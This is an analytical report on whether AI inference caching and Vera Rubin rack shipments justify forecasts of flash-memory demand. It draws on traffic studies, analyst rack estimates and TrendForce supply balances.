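A 96 GiB cache achieved a high hit rate on the service with more agent traffic, although it could hold less than 0.2% of the distinct data. But that service received only 327,500 requests in a week, about one every two seconds. A larger operator would produce far more cache per minute, so the 96 GiB figure doesn't apply to it. The 30-minute figure probably still applies, because a service's size has little effect on how quickly its users and agents send their next request.

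Li and colleagues measured capacity directly, using coding agents on Kingsoft's cloud. Their method assumes that a full cache deletes whatever has gone unused the longest. Each time a request needs a block, the software counts how many other blocks the service has used since that block's last use. If the count is lower than the number of blocks a cache can hold, that cache would still hold the block. A single pass through the traffic therefore gives the hit rate for every capacity, and the predicted rates closely matched those of real caches of several sizes.

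In a sequence of 24,000 requests, a 1 TiB cache was enough for 95% of requests to achieve the hit rate they would have had with unlimited storage, and 5 TiB was enough for 99%. For 99.9%, the required capacity kept growing throughout the measurements. Li and colleagues note that 5 TiB could fit in the CPU memory and local disks of one GPU server. They do not report how many GPUs served the traffic, so the figure can't be converted into terabytes per GPU.

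An operator may still want the last few points of hit rate because each one is worth more than the one before. If the time needed to fetch the cache is negligible, Li and colleagues' formula for the speed at which a model processes its input is:

**Input speed = speed without a cache ÷ (1 − hit rate)**

Raising the hit rate from 80% to 90% doubles the speed, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. A curve of hit rate against capacity can therefore look flat even where adding storage still saves a lot of computing.

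### What Microsoft would gain by keeping everything

Arya and colleagues tested the effect of keeping cache for longer, using records of 17 million Deep Research model calls in 691,000 sessions over eight days in June 2026. They calculated the service's peak memory use if it kept each session's cache from the first call to the last, then repeated the calculation with limits on how long an inactive session could keep its cache. They assumed the Llama-2-70B layout for all sizes.

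| Delete a session's cache after | Peak memory needed (TB) | Calls that must recompute their context |
|---|---|---|
| The last call of the session | 501.8 | 4.07% |
| 1 hour without a call | 140.8 | 4.53% |
| 15 minutes without a call | 97.2 | 5.2% |

The last 361 TB would prevent recomputation in fewer than one call in 200. But with a limit of one minute, 14.1% of calls would have to recompute their context.

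Even the highest figure, 501.8 TB, is small compared with the hardware estimates. A fully equipped Vera Rubin rack would have 1,152 TB of context storage, more than twice what all of Deep Research needed at its peak. The 501.8 TB figure is also deliberately high, because the calculation assumes every session is at its maximum size from start to finish. At DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, the same sessions would need only 1.4 TB.

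Deep Research is a small part of Microsoft's traffic, however. The company's Enterprise Chat had about 349,000 sessions open at once, compared with 11,358 for Deep Research. A typical chat session needs about 11 GB in the Llama-2-70B layout, so storing all the open sessions would take nearly 4,000 TB, or the context storage of three to four racks. The study does not report how many GPUs run either service, so the storage needed per GPU cannot be calculated.

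Arya and colleagues considered GPU memory, where an hour of idle cache is expensive. Flash costs much less per byte, which makes longer storage, such as DeepSeek's 72 hours, easier to justify. DeepSeek found that its main cache was still used occasionally long after a session, unlike the small cache for recent tokens. Liu and colleagues found the same for system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of many requests. A few of these remained useful for more than three days, but they made up less than 5% of the distinct blocks.

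The Microsoft data also support shared storage for a reason that has little to do with capacity. The system found 89% of the context in the cache when consecutive calls in a Deep Research session went to the same deployment (one running copy of the model), but 29% when the next call went to another deployment of the same model in the same region. The sessions that moved may have differed in other ways, but the single-model assistant in the study showed a similar drop. A pool that every GPU in a pod can read, like Nvidia's, could recover some of this loss with a fraction of 16 TB per GPU. Buyers could therefore have good reason to adopt context storage but install much less of it than Citi assumed.

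### Longer contexts and smaller caches

Agents increase the amount of text a model has to keep. In Deep Research, the agent's own software made 89% of the model calls, and each call added search results or other material to the context. The median context grew from 9,764 tokens on the first call to 68,118 on the thirtieth. On the agent-heavy service that Liu and colleagues studied, the average request had 32,000 tokens and the longest 1% had more than 219,000. That average is much larger than the 6,000 tokens Alibaba recorded a year earlier, but the products are different, so the comparison does not give a growth rate.

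In 91% of Deep Research sessions with more than one call, the context shrank at least once. Arya and colleagues could not see the cause, though software that summarises or cuts old text when the context gets too long would have this effect.

Longer answers have a smaller effect on storage than longer inputs. Less than 2% of the tokens that Microsoft's models processed were output. That percentage understates the effect, because the total includes the same context again on every call. Deep Research produced about one token of output for every ten new tokens of context, so doubling the length of its answers would add roughly a tenth to the cache. Services in which a model reasons at length about a short question would see a larger increase.

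Over the same period, cache sizes have fallen sharply in some models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two models with DeepSeek's V3.2 of 2025. At a context of one million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as V3.2, and the smaller V4-Flash needs 7%. Both need about 2% as much as a common grouped-query design. V4.1-Flash, released a few months later, needs about a quarter as much cache in GPU memory as V4-Flash and about an eighth as much in long-term storage.

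Part of that last reduction came from a change in how DeepSeek runs the model. With V4, the cache for recent tokens took up nearly half of the long-term storage. DeepSeek stopped saving it there, and the model now recalculates it when it is missing. An exact recalculation would require processing 5,120 tokens, 128 for each of the 40 layers. DeepSeek processes only the last 128 tokens and found that the approximate result had a negligible effect on the answers. An operator can nearly halve its need for flash this way without buying or replacing hardware.

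Operators can also compress the cache of existing models. Arya and colleagues simulated a Deep Research service with a tenth of the memory it needed in its busiest hour. When the system deleted the least recently used cache, 63% of calls had to recompute their context. Perfect knowledge of future requests would have reduced the share to 31%. Keeping 4-bit copies of the least recently used cache did better, reducing it to 13.6%.

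The combined effect of the two trends depends on the model. A context of one million tokens takes 0.89 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the 6,000-token conversation in the Alibaba study would take 2 GB in the Llama-2-70B layout, so compression has more than offset a context over 160 times as long. GLM-5.2, also in use in 2026, needs 67 times as many bytes per token as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Microsoft keeps the details of its models confidential, and if other large companies' models are closer to GLM-5.2, the effect of longer contexts may still outweigh that of compression.

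Compression also changes how people use models. DeepSeek presents it as a way to make million-token contexts routine and to run agents on longer tasks. Smaller caches also cost less to store, which makes it reasonable to keep them for days instead of minutes. Longer contexts and longer storage will therefore use some of the saved bytes, but they would have to increase several hundredfold to cancel out the full difference between the Llama-2-70B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash layouts.

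### SanDisk's forecasts

In January 2026, SanDisk forecast that KV cache would add 75 to 100 EB of demand for flash in 2027, and twice that in 2028. At 16 TB per GPU, the 2027 figure corresponds to 4.7 to 6.3 million GPUs, or 65,000 to 87,000 Vera Rubin racks. Citi's forecast of 115.2 EB is higher because Citi assumed 100,000 racks. If SanDisk also started from Nvidia's 16 TB, the two forecasts don't independently support each other.

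The forecast 100 EB of flash would hold about 305 trillion tokens in the Llama-2-70B layout. That is enough for 2.3 billion research sessions in progress at once, at the average of 44 GB per session in Microsoft's peak estimate. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same flash would hold 112,000 trillion tokens. A hypothetical one billion users would each get 100 GB. That holds 305,000 tokens in the older layout, which a few agent sessions would fill, or 112 million tokens in the newer one, equal to the text of more than 800 long books. The forecast is plausible if most models in 2027 have large caches, or if operators keep cache for much longer than the traffic studies suggest is useful, but it is hard to reconcile with wide use of compression like DeepSeek's.

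Counterpoint Research's *SanDisk Investor Day* (2026) summarises a longer-term forecast that SanDisk gave investors in August. By 2030, the company expects AI data centres to need 1.2 zettabytes (1,200 EB) of flash, and stored KV cache to occupy more than 1,000 EB. The 1,200 EB refers to shipments, apparently in a single year. The 1,000 EB is the total installed by then, including drives from earlier years, so it is not part of the 1,200 EB.

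The August forecast is roughly the January one extended to 2030. If purchases were 75 to 100 EB in 2027 and doubled every year, they would total 1,125 to 1,500 EB by the end of 2030. For the same hypothetical billion users, 1,000 EB is 1 TB each, enough for 3 million tokens in the Llama-2-70B layout or 1.1 billion in DeepSeek's. SanDisk's forecast will therefore be right only if the number of agents increases greatly or bytes per token stop falling.

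SanDisk sells flash, and its share price benefits when investors expect demand to exceed supply. It also has multi-year supply contracts with eight customers, so it may know about purchasing plans that outsiders don't. Counterpoint Research finds the demand case convincing for now and repeats SanDisk's argument that the storage needed per token is rising, but it says whether that rise will continue is an open question. Storage per token has fallen steeply in DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek published the V4.1-Flash results a month after SanDisk's presentation.

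### Storage for training

SanDisk's figure for AI data centres presumably also includes storage for training. As with Apertus, the text takes little space. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which at 4 bytes each take up 132 TB, about 11% of the context storage in a fully equipped rack. Images take much more. DeepSeek trained the part of V4.1-Flash that processes images on about 47 billion image-caption pairs, which would fill 4,700 TB at an assumed 100 kilobytes per image.

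Checkpoints fall between the two. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. If a checkpoint stores each weight and one running statistic per weight as 4-byte numbers, it takes 12.8 TB, and a hundred checkpoints take 1,280 TB. That is slightly more than one rack's context storage, but it covers a whole training run, which may use thousands of GPUs.

The supercomputer that Coles and colleagues used for Apertus has 5,000 TB of flash and 100,000 TB of disk. That is 1.2 TB of flash and 24 TB of disk per GPU if it has only the 4,096 GPUs used in the largest runs, and less if it has more. The flash is less than a tenth of the 16 TB per GPU that Citi assumed for context storage. A company that trains on video would need more of both, but if its split between flash and disk is similar, most of the extra demand will be for nearline hard disks.

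## How accurate forecasts of accelerator shipments have been

Citi's estimates of flash demand depend on a forecast of 30,000 Vera Rubin racks in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027. Such forecasts have a poor record. Analysts' early figures for Nvidia's 2025 racks were about two to three times too high, and the forecasts as revised in early 2025 were closer but could still be off by more than 25%. Citi's 2026 figure is almost certainly too high by more than a factor of two.

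### How analysts count racks

Nvidia does not publish how many racks it ships. Analysts estimate the number from the factories that package the chips, from the companies that assemble the racks, or from Nvidia's revenue.

The calculation from packaging is:

**Racks = wafers packaged × GPUs per wafer × fraction of GPUs installed in racks ÷ GPUs per rack**

The American investment bank KeyBanc made an estimate of this kind in April 2026 after talking to suppliers in Asia. According to GMT8 Press' *KeyBanc*, the bank expected Nvidia to have 650,000 units (presumably wafers) of CoWoS packaging capacity in 2026, enough for 5.5 to 6 million Blackwell GPUs, 1.5 million newer Rubin GPUs and 1 million older Hopper GPUs, or 12 to 13 GPUs per wafer. But packaging capacity only sets a maximum. KeyBanc had just cut its Rubin figure from 2 million because the new generation of HBM had not yet passed its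 tests, even though Nvidia had secured the packaging.

Analysts consult assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which know how many racks they have built. But each company sees only its own orders and has reason to sound confident. Foxconn and Quanta described their deliveries as on schedule in early 2025, just as analysts were halving their forecasts. In June 2026, Lee's *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (2026) reported that suppliers expected the transition to Vera Rubin to be over by the end of that month, with shipments rising from the third quarter. Lee's *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* (2026) reported that in late August the same companies were still relying on older Nvidia racks, other firms' AI chips and ordinary servers to fill the gap before volume production. Some assemblers give no quantities.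 ASUS announced in November that it would ship more Vera Rubin racks in the fourth quarter, but EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) notes that it did not disclose a target or the size of its orders.

The calculation from revenue is a division:

**Racks = revenue from racks ÷ price per rack**

Analysts can estimate rack shipments by dividing Nvidia's quarterly revenue by an assumed price per rack, but that price can change quickly. *輝達AI機櫃產品世代交替 預估明年NVL72產值貢獻可突破7100億美元* (高, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that NVL72 shipments will grow by at least 50% in 2027 while their total value grows by 214%. With 50% growth in racks, the average value per rack would slightly more than double (3.14 ÷ 1.5 = 2.1). An analyst who divided 2027 revenue by a 2026 price would therefore count about twice as many racks as Nvidia had sold. Revenue and shipments may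 also fall in different periods, because Nvidia's quarters end in January, April, July and October, and it may book a sale before an assembler has finished the rack.

### The record for 2025

Nvidia's main rack in 2025 was the GB200 NVL72, which used Blackwell GPUs. Analysts at first expected 50,000 to 80,000 of these racks to ship that year. In January 2025, unnamed analysts quoted by the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes cut the forecast to between 25,000 and 35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*. A translated post on the chip-industry site SemiWiki describes how the investment bank Morgan Stanley lowered its own forecast a few weeks later. In December, the bank estimated the year's total would be 27,300, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?*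 (2025).

| Forecast for 2025 | Racks | Compared with 27,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Early forecasts | 50,000–80,000 | 1.8 to 2.9 times as many |
| Analysts quoted by DigiTimes, January 2025 | 25,000–35,000 | 8% too low to 28% too high |
| Morgan Stanley, before its cut | 30,000–35,000 | 10% to 28% too high |
| Morgan Stanley, after its cut | 20,000–25,000 | 8% to 27% too low |
| Morgan Stanley, pessimistic case | under 20,000 | more than 27% too low |

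Morgan Stanley's cut left its forecast about as inaccurate as before. The midpoint of the old range was 19% too high, and the midpoint of the new one was 18% too low. The bank based the cut on customers' budgets, mainly on slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending. Capital spending also pays for buildings and other computers, so it is only loosely related to sales of one product. Morgan Stanley named networking and power as the main obstacles to GB200 production, and neither has much to do with Microsoft's planned spending.

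The total of 27,300 racks is also an estimate, made with three weeks of the year left. Morgan Stanley had put the total at 28,000 shortly before. The 27,300 racks include the GB300, an updated model that the early GB200 forecasts left out. If, for illustration, 5,000 of the racks were GB300s, the GB200 total would be 22,300. The early forecasts would then be 2.2 to 3.6 times too high, and Morgan Stanley's lowered range would be correct. But some customers probably bought the GB300 in place of the GB200, so the combined total is a fairer measure of how many racks Nvidia could sell.

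The forecasts covered only racks with Nvidia's own Arm-based CPUs, but Tom's Hardware points out that customers could also buy Blackwell GPUs in servers with x86 processors. It suggests that some may have preferred these servers to avoid rewriting software or installing the cooling that an NVL72 needs. If so, the cut in racks would overstate the fall in demand for GPUs, and therefore for HBM.

Morgan Stanley's monthly figures help explain why annual forecasts go so wrong. The bank estimated output of about 5,500 racks in November 2025, up 29% from October, and those two months account for more than a third of the year's total. An analyst can correctly predict how many racks the factories will eventually make each month and still be far off for the year if production starts late. When output rises this steeply, a one-month delay removes a month of output at the year-end rate, which here is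 about a fifth of the annual total.

In December, Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast from 60,000–70,000 racks to 70,000–80,000, citing confidence in the supply chain. Nomura now expects 60,000 NVL72 racks. If the two banks are counting the same thing, Morgan Stanley's new range was 17% to 33% above Nomura's figure, and its earlier range was closer. Multiplying November's output by twelve would have given a forecast of 66,000.

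### Why chips divided by 72 does not give racks

The 1.5 million Rubin GPUs in KeyBanc's forecast would fill about 20,800 racks at 72 per rack. But the bank forecast only about 6,000 Vera Rubin racks for 2026, which would use 432,000 GPUs, or 29% of the 1.5 million.

Some of the other GPUs go into different machines. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA藍圖曝AI轉向整機櫃 Rubin Ultra、Groq 3 LPX-Next 2H27接棒* (2026) lists two smaller systems, NVL4 and NVL8, that entered production alongside the NVL72. The rest are in racks still unfinished on 31 December. After packaging, a GPU still has to go onto a board and into a rack, which the assembler then tests. *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (杨, 2026) explains that a shortage of any one part, from circuit boards to power supplies and cooling, can stop the whole rack.

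The time this takes matters most in a product's first year. The table uses an invented schedule in which the factories package KeyBanc's 1.5 million GPUs between July and December, in monthly batches of 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 450,000. It also assumes that every GPU goes into an NVL72 rack.

| Time from packaged GPU to shipped rack | GPUs that ship in racks by December | Racks shipped in the year |
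|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500,000 | 20,800 |
| 1 month | 1,050,000 | 14,600 |
| 2 months | 650,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 months | 350,000 | 4,900 |

A lag of two to three months is enough to explain KeyBanc's 6,000, even if no GPUs went elsewhere. Once output is steady, the lag has little effect, because GPUs left over from the previous year offset those still waiting at the end of this one.

KeyBanc's revision in April is consistent with this. It cut its GPU forecast by 25% and its forecast of 12,000 to 14,000 racks by at least half. The bank removed 500,000 GPUs from its forecast, about as many as the removed racks would have held (432,000 to 576,000). Both before and after the revision, the forecast left about a million GPUs outside Vera Rubin racks at the end of the year. All of the lost output therefore came out of the racks, which is why a moderate error in the chip forecast became a large one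 in the rack forecast.

At 72 GPUs each, Citi's 30,000 racks would need 2.16 million GPUs. That is slightly more than the total Rubin output in KeyBanc's original forecast, so Citi may have started from a similar total and divided by 72. Nomura had also expected about 2 million Rubin GPUs in 2026, but lowered its forecast to 1.63 million in November. Even if all of those GPUs had gone into finished racks immediately, they would have filled only 22,600.

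Whether to count GPUs or racks depends on the component. HBM is added at the packaging stage, so a year's HBM demand follows the number of GPUs packaged that year, including those not installed in a rack until the following January. Context storage is useful only to a customer with a working system, so estimates of demand for it should start from the number of racks.

### How many Vera Rubin racks Nvidia has delivered

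Nvidia announced with its November results that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, but there was no public count of shipments at the start of December 2026. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as operators with racks running, and notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price.

According to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the earnings call, interim chief executive Colette Kress put Rubin revenue at nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, the first with volume shipments. Converting that revenue into a number of racks requires a price per rack. TrendForce forecasts more than $710 billion for NVL72 racks in 2027, up 214%, which implies about $226 billion in 2026. Dividing that by Nomura's 60,000 racks gives an average of $3.8 million each,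 which mostly reflects the price of the GB300. TrendForce expects a Vera Rubin system to sell for twice as much as a GB300, which would be roughly $7.5 million.

Part of that price goes to the assembler and other suppliers, so Nvidia's revenue per rack must be lower. $20 billion would pay for about 2,700 racks at $7.5 million each, or 5,000 at $4 million each. Some of the revenue probably came from smaller systems, which would reduce both rack counts.

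This is precise enough to test Citi's forecast. To reach 30,000 racks by the end of December, Nvidia would have to deliver at least another 25,000 in less than ten weeks. Even at $4 million each, those racks would bring in $100 billion. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion from all its products for the fourteen-week quarter, so its total sales in those ten weeks should come to about $90 billion, less than the racks alone would bring in.

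KeyBanc's forecast of 6,000 racks looks much more accurate. If Vera Rubin sales continued at the pace of the first quarter, the total by the end of December would be between 4,700 and 8,800 racks, and at twice that pace between 6,800 and 12,700. Sales of a new product normally rise, so 6,000 may be somewhat low, though parts shortages could limit the increase. Lee and Li (2026), in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*, reported in November that Vera Rubin faced supply constraints. At Citi's 1,152 TB per rack, 6,000 racks would need 6.9 EB of context storage instead of 34.6 EB.

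In August, Nvidia itself forecast $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, and actual sales were very close to that. But Nvidia already had its customers' orders and was forecasting only a few months ahead.

### Forecasts for 2027

In November, Nomura lowered its forecast for NVL72 racks in 2026 and raised its forecast for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Both forecasts cover every generation of NVL72 rack.

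| Year | Nomura's previous forecast | Nomura's forecast in November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 62,000 | 60,000 | −2,000 |
| 2027 | 66,000 | 75,000 | +9,000 |
| Both years | 128,000 | 135,000 | +7,000 |

Citi forecasts 100,000 Vera Rubin racks for 2027, a third more than Nomura's total for all models. The gap for Vera Rubin alone is wider, since TrendForce expects demand for the GB300 to last through the first half of 2027, and Nomura's total would include those racks. If two-thirds of Nomura's racks were Vera Rubin, for example, that would be 50,000, half of Citi's number.

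TrendForce is more optimistic than Nomura. Applying TrendForce's 50% growth to Nomura's 60,000 racks would give 90,000 racks in 2027, compared with Nomura's forecast of 75,000. KeyBanc expects Nvidia's packaging capacity to grow by only 29%, but the number of racks can grow faster than packaging capacity for a year if GPUs are left over from the year before. KeyBanc's 2026 forecast includes about a million Rubin GPUs outside racks. These would fill nearly 15,000 racks, minus those used in smaller systems.

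Much of Nomura's forecast depends on a few fast-growing buyers. It expects SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, and the neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) to take 55% to 60% of Nvidia's racks in 2027, or 41,000 to 45,000. SpaceX plans to expand its computing capacity from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to more than 13 a year later. According to 杨, Nomura assumes an increase of about 7 gigawatts, so it has discounted the plan. Whether the rest turns into orders will depend on construction, electricity and finance.

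### Delayed racks and cancelled racks

Delaying or cancelling a rack lowers that year's forecast by the same amount, but a delayed rack still needs its memory and storage the next year. Distinguishing the two therefore requires a two-year total. If Nomura had only postponed 2,000 racks, its 2027 forecast would have risen to 68,000 and its two-year total would have stayed at 128,000. The total rose by 7,000, so Nomura expects more demand as well as later deliveries.

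The same test isn't possible for 2025. The early forecasts were at least 22,700 racks above the eventual estimate, but without matching 2026 forecasts from the same analysts, there is no way to tell how many of those racks customers bought a year later and how many were forecast only because the analysts were too optimistic.

A delay to one model may not reduce the year's total shipments by much. Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin GPUs by 390,000, enough for 5,400 racks, but it cut its forecast for all NVL72 racks by only 2,000. Some of the GPUs cut from the forecast would have missed the end of the year anyway, and older models can fill part of the gap, as Lee found they were doing in August. A delay therefore reduces demand for products tied to Vera Rubin, such as Nvidia's context storage, more than it reduces demand for HBM, which the older racks also use.

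Postponed racks also need room in the next year's production. If packaging or HBM is already fully booked for 2027, the postponed racks push others into 2028, and the shortage lasts longer. Customers' buildings can also cause delays. Kress told investors that Nvidia considers whether a customer's site and funding are ready when it allocates supply, so a company with an unfinished data centre may lose its place to one that can install the racks at once. Nvidia's total for the year would then be unchanged. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the large cloud companies needed about a month after delivery to bring Vera Rubin into production, half as long as they needed for its predecessor. A rack that ships in December may therefore add no computing until January.

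Some interruptions could become either delays or cancellations. In late November, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries while the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips. If the US government allows the sales, the servers will arrive late. If it forbids them, Nvidia can look for other buyers, but cancelling the orders would not return the HBM in servers already built to the market as a separate part.

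## Industry forecasts of total output and demand

Racks are only one use of memory and storage, so predicting a shortage requires a forecast of total output and demand, known as a balance. In July 2026, TrendForce expected NAND flash to remain in short supply until the second half of 2027. In November, it expected a NAND flash surplus and a DRAM shortage in 2027.

### How a research firm builds a balance

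A forecaster estimates output maker by maker, because each company has its own factories and plans. TrendForce's *2026 NAND Flash*, for example, has a separate growth rate for each supplier. The method is the earlier formula for output in bits, applied to yearly changes:

**Output growth = (1 + wafer growth) × (1 + growth in bits per wafer) × (1 + yield growth) − 1**

For flash, most of the growth usually comes from bits per wafer. Flash chips stack memory cells in layers, so a process with more layers fits more bits on each wafer. Makers can also switch a wafer from the more common TLC flash, which holds three bits per cell, to QLC, which holds four, and get up to a third more bits. If a maker starts 5% fewer wafers because a new process takes longer, gets 35% more bits from each, and loses 1% of its yield while engineers adjust the process, output still grows by 27% (0.95 × 1.35 × 0.99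 = 1.27) without a new building.

On the demand side, the forecaster multiplies the number of devices of each type by the flash in each and adds up the results:

**Demand = servers × flash per server + phones × flash per phone + PCs × flash per PC + other uses**

TrendForce publishes the comparison as a sufficiency ratio, which is in effect:

**Sufficiency ratio = output ÷ demand − 1**

A ratio of −5% means factories make 95% of what buyers want. Because the ratio is a small difference between two large estimates, modest errors can change its sign. If true output is 3% higher than the forecaster thinks and true demand is 2% lower, a 5% shortage disappears. Errors that large would not be surprising, since TrendForce's forecast for phone production in 2026 ranges from a 15% fall to a 20% fall.

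A balance for 2026 also leaves out the phone and PC buyers whom that year's high prices had already put off.

### From a flash shortage to a surplus

In July, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027, Easing Supply Constraints* (2026) estimated that flash supply would fall 4% to 5% short of demand in 2026. Manufacturers had little spare factory space and prioritized DRAM when they expanded, so they relied on process upgrades to increase flash output.

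In November 2025, TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026, with Limited Impact* (2025) forecast only a modest rise in memory makers' investment in 2026. DQ India's *Memory industry to maintain cautious capEx in 2026, with limited impact* reports that Micron planned to raise its flash spending by 63%, while Samsung and SK Hynix planned to cut or limit theirs to concentrate on HBM and other DRAM. High demand for DRAM therefore helped cause the flash shortage.

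TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the big flash makers had resumed their expansion plans, with new factory capacity due in 2027 and 2028. In November, TrendForce forecast that flash output would grow by 25% to 30% in 2027, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026).

If 2026 demand is 100, the July shortage puts output at 95 to 96. Growth of 25% to 30% would raise output to between 119 and 125 in 2027, and demand would have to grow by about 19% to 25% to match it. TrendForce's forecast of a surplus therefore implies that it expects demand to grow more slowly than that. The range for output growth is five percentage points wide, as large as the 2026 shortage.

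TrendForce changed its forecast mainly because Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for data-centre SSDs. They could not get enough GPUs, already had large stocks of drives, and were competing fiercely on the price of tokens. American cloud companies raised their forecasts for 2027 at the same time, but the Chinese cuts were larger. Kwon (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, dates the start of the cuts to the middle of the fourth quarter, so the July forecast could not have included them.

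TrendForce had expected contract prices to fall in the third quarter of 2027, but its revised forecast said the fall could start in the second, according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026). Evertiq reports a forecast fall of up to 5% in the first quarter, followed by declines in every type of flash product from the second.

Only a year earlier, TrendForce had called the surge in flash demand structural rather than temporary, according to DQ India. It could still be right about long-term growth in AI storage, because supply can exceed demand even as demand grows, if output grows faster. But the speed of the change is a reason to be cautious about any forecast for late 2027.

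Investment will probably not correct the surplus quickly. TrendForce expects flash makers to spend $29.9 billion in 2027, up 26.7%. Because factories take years to build and equip, much of that spending will not add to output until 2028 or later. TechSpot reports that the Chinese flash maker YMTC, unlike the other large suppliers, has "slightly trimmed" its expansion.

Kwon (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that YMTC had 14% of flash shipments in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to reach nearly 19% of output as their new equipment comes into use. If both figures measure roughly the same thing and world output grows by 27.5%, Chinese makers would provide more than a third of the increase. Chinese cloud companies are also cutting orders, so much of the surplus could appear in China first. Buyers elsewhere would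 benefit only if they can use YMTC's chips, or if Chinese customers switch to YMTC and leave more of Samsung's and SK Hynix's output for others.

Flash could stay expensive in 2027 despite the forecast surplus. TrendForce expects flash revenue to grow by 29% that year, about as fast as output, which implies an average price close to that of 2026. The forecast surplus is therefore the amount by which output would exceed what customers would buy at high prices.

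### How much of the relief comes from phones and PCs

Servers took more than 40% of flash by July 2026, while phones and notebooks together still took nearly 40%. TrendForce expected phone production to fall by 15% to 20% and notebook shipments by about 10% in 2026, and expected smaller declines in both in 2027.

Phone and notebook production fell enough in 2026 to hide much of the shortage. Suppose total demand in 2026 was 100, with phones and notebooks accounting for 40. With production at its 2025 level and the same storage in each device, they would have needed 44 if their combined production fell by 10%, or 50 if it fell by 20%. The market would then have been about 9% to 13% short instead of 4% to 5%. High memory prices caused part of the decline, so some phone and PC buyers had already been priced out before TrendForce measured the gap.

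The table shows how fast server demand would have to grow in 2027 to use all the flash. It is based on assumed 2026 demand of 42 for servers, 38 for phones and notebooks, and 20 for other uses, which stay unchanged. Output grows by 27.5%, from 95.5 to 121.8.

| Change in flash for phones and notebooks, 2027 | Their demand (2026 total = 100) | Growth in server demand that would use all output |
|---|---|---|
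| +10% | 41.8 | 43% |
| None | 38.0 | 52% |
| −10% | 34.2 | 61% |
| −20% | 30.4 | 70% |

If phone and notebook demand falls 10%, about 30 more units of flash become available than in 2026. Higher factory output provides 26 of them and lower device demand provides 4, or about an eighth. Closing the 2026 shortage takes 4.5 units, which leaves about 26 for growth in server demand. If phones and notebooks would otherwise have used 10% more flash, the drop in their demand contributes nearly 8 units, or closer to a quarter. Most of the extra flash therefore comes from higher output, but the 4 units from lower device demand would nearly cover the 2026 shortage.

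Demand for flash in these devices can fall by 10% with a smaller fall in sales if each device also has less storage. TrendForce expects brands to reduce storage to keep prices down. If sales fall by 5% and the average device has 5% less storage, demand falls by almost 10%.

Growth of 61% in server demand for flash would be very fast. TrendForce expects server shipments to grow faster than the 17% of 2026. If they grew by 20%, each server would need about 34% more flash. Context storage could account for part of that growth. On Citi's figures for flash and world demand, its 115.2 EB alone would add 22 percentage points to the growth in server demand, or 11 if Nvidia ships half as many racks. In *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026), TrendForce names wider use of AI agents as the development most likely to absorb the extra flash.

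### The same shortage for different buyers

A world total cannot show whether AI companies get the flash they want. If demand is 100 and output is 95.5, every buyer might receive 4.5% less than it ordered. Or server buyers might receive their full orders, leaving the other buyers with 7.8% less than they ordered. The sufficiency ratio is −4.5% in both cases, but AI data centres have no shortage in the second.

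The second case is closer to what happened in 2026. Makers prioritised SSDs for data centres, and by August server and cloud customers had agreed contract prices early, while talks with consumer companies were stuck. Module makers, which buy memory chips and build them into finished products, had built up stocks because consumers were buying so little. An AI company can therefore infer little about its own deliveries from a shortage of a few per cent in the world total.

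Conversely, there can be too much flash in total but too little of the kind AI companies need. Spare chips for cheap phones would not solve the problems that TrendForce's *2026 NAND Flash* reports for high-capacity SSDs, which had trouble with yield and with the tests a customer runs before accepting a new drive.

### Why sellers expect a longer shortage

Many companies in the memory business forecast longer shortages than TrendForce does. Shilov (2026), in *Silicon Motion increases sales of SSD controllers amid NAND shortage*, reported in June that Silicon Motion expected flash supply to become "even worse" in 2027. The company makes controllers, the chips that manage the flash inside an SSD. Its warning is a little more credible than one from a flash maker because a shortage can hurt its sales, as customers who can't get flash don't need controllers either. Still, its sales were rising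 despite the shortage, and such a warning may persuade customers to order early.

Phison sells controllers and complete drives, and it had a stronger interest in high flash prices because it buys flash and resells it. *Phison says NAND shortage has no end in sight* (Han, 2026) reported in June that customers had booked orders into the second quarter of 2027. Phison's chief executive, Khein-seng Pua, argued that AI was using up memory capacity and increasing demand for storage.

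Advance orders are weak evidence for a forecast. Chinese cloud companies bought large numbers of drives, but a few months later they had more than they needed and cut their orders for the next year. Some of the apparent demand during the shortage may have been buyers building up stock.

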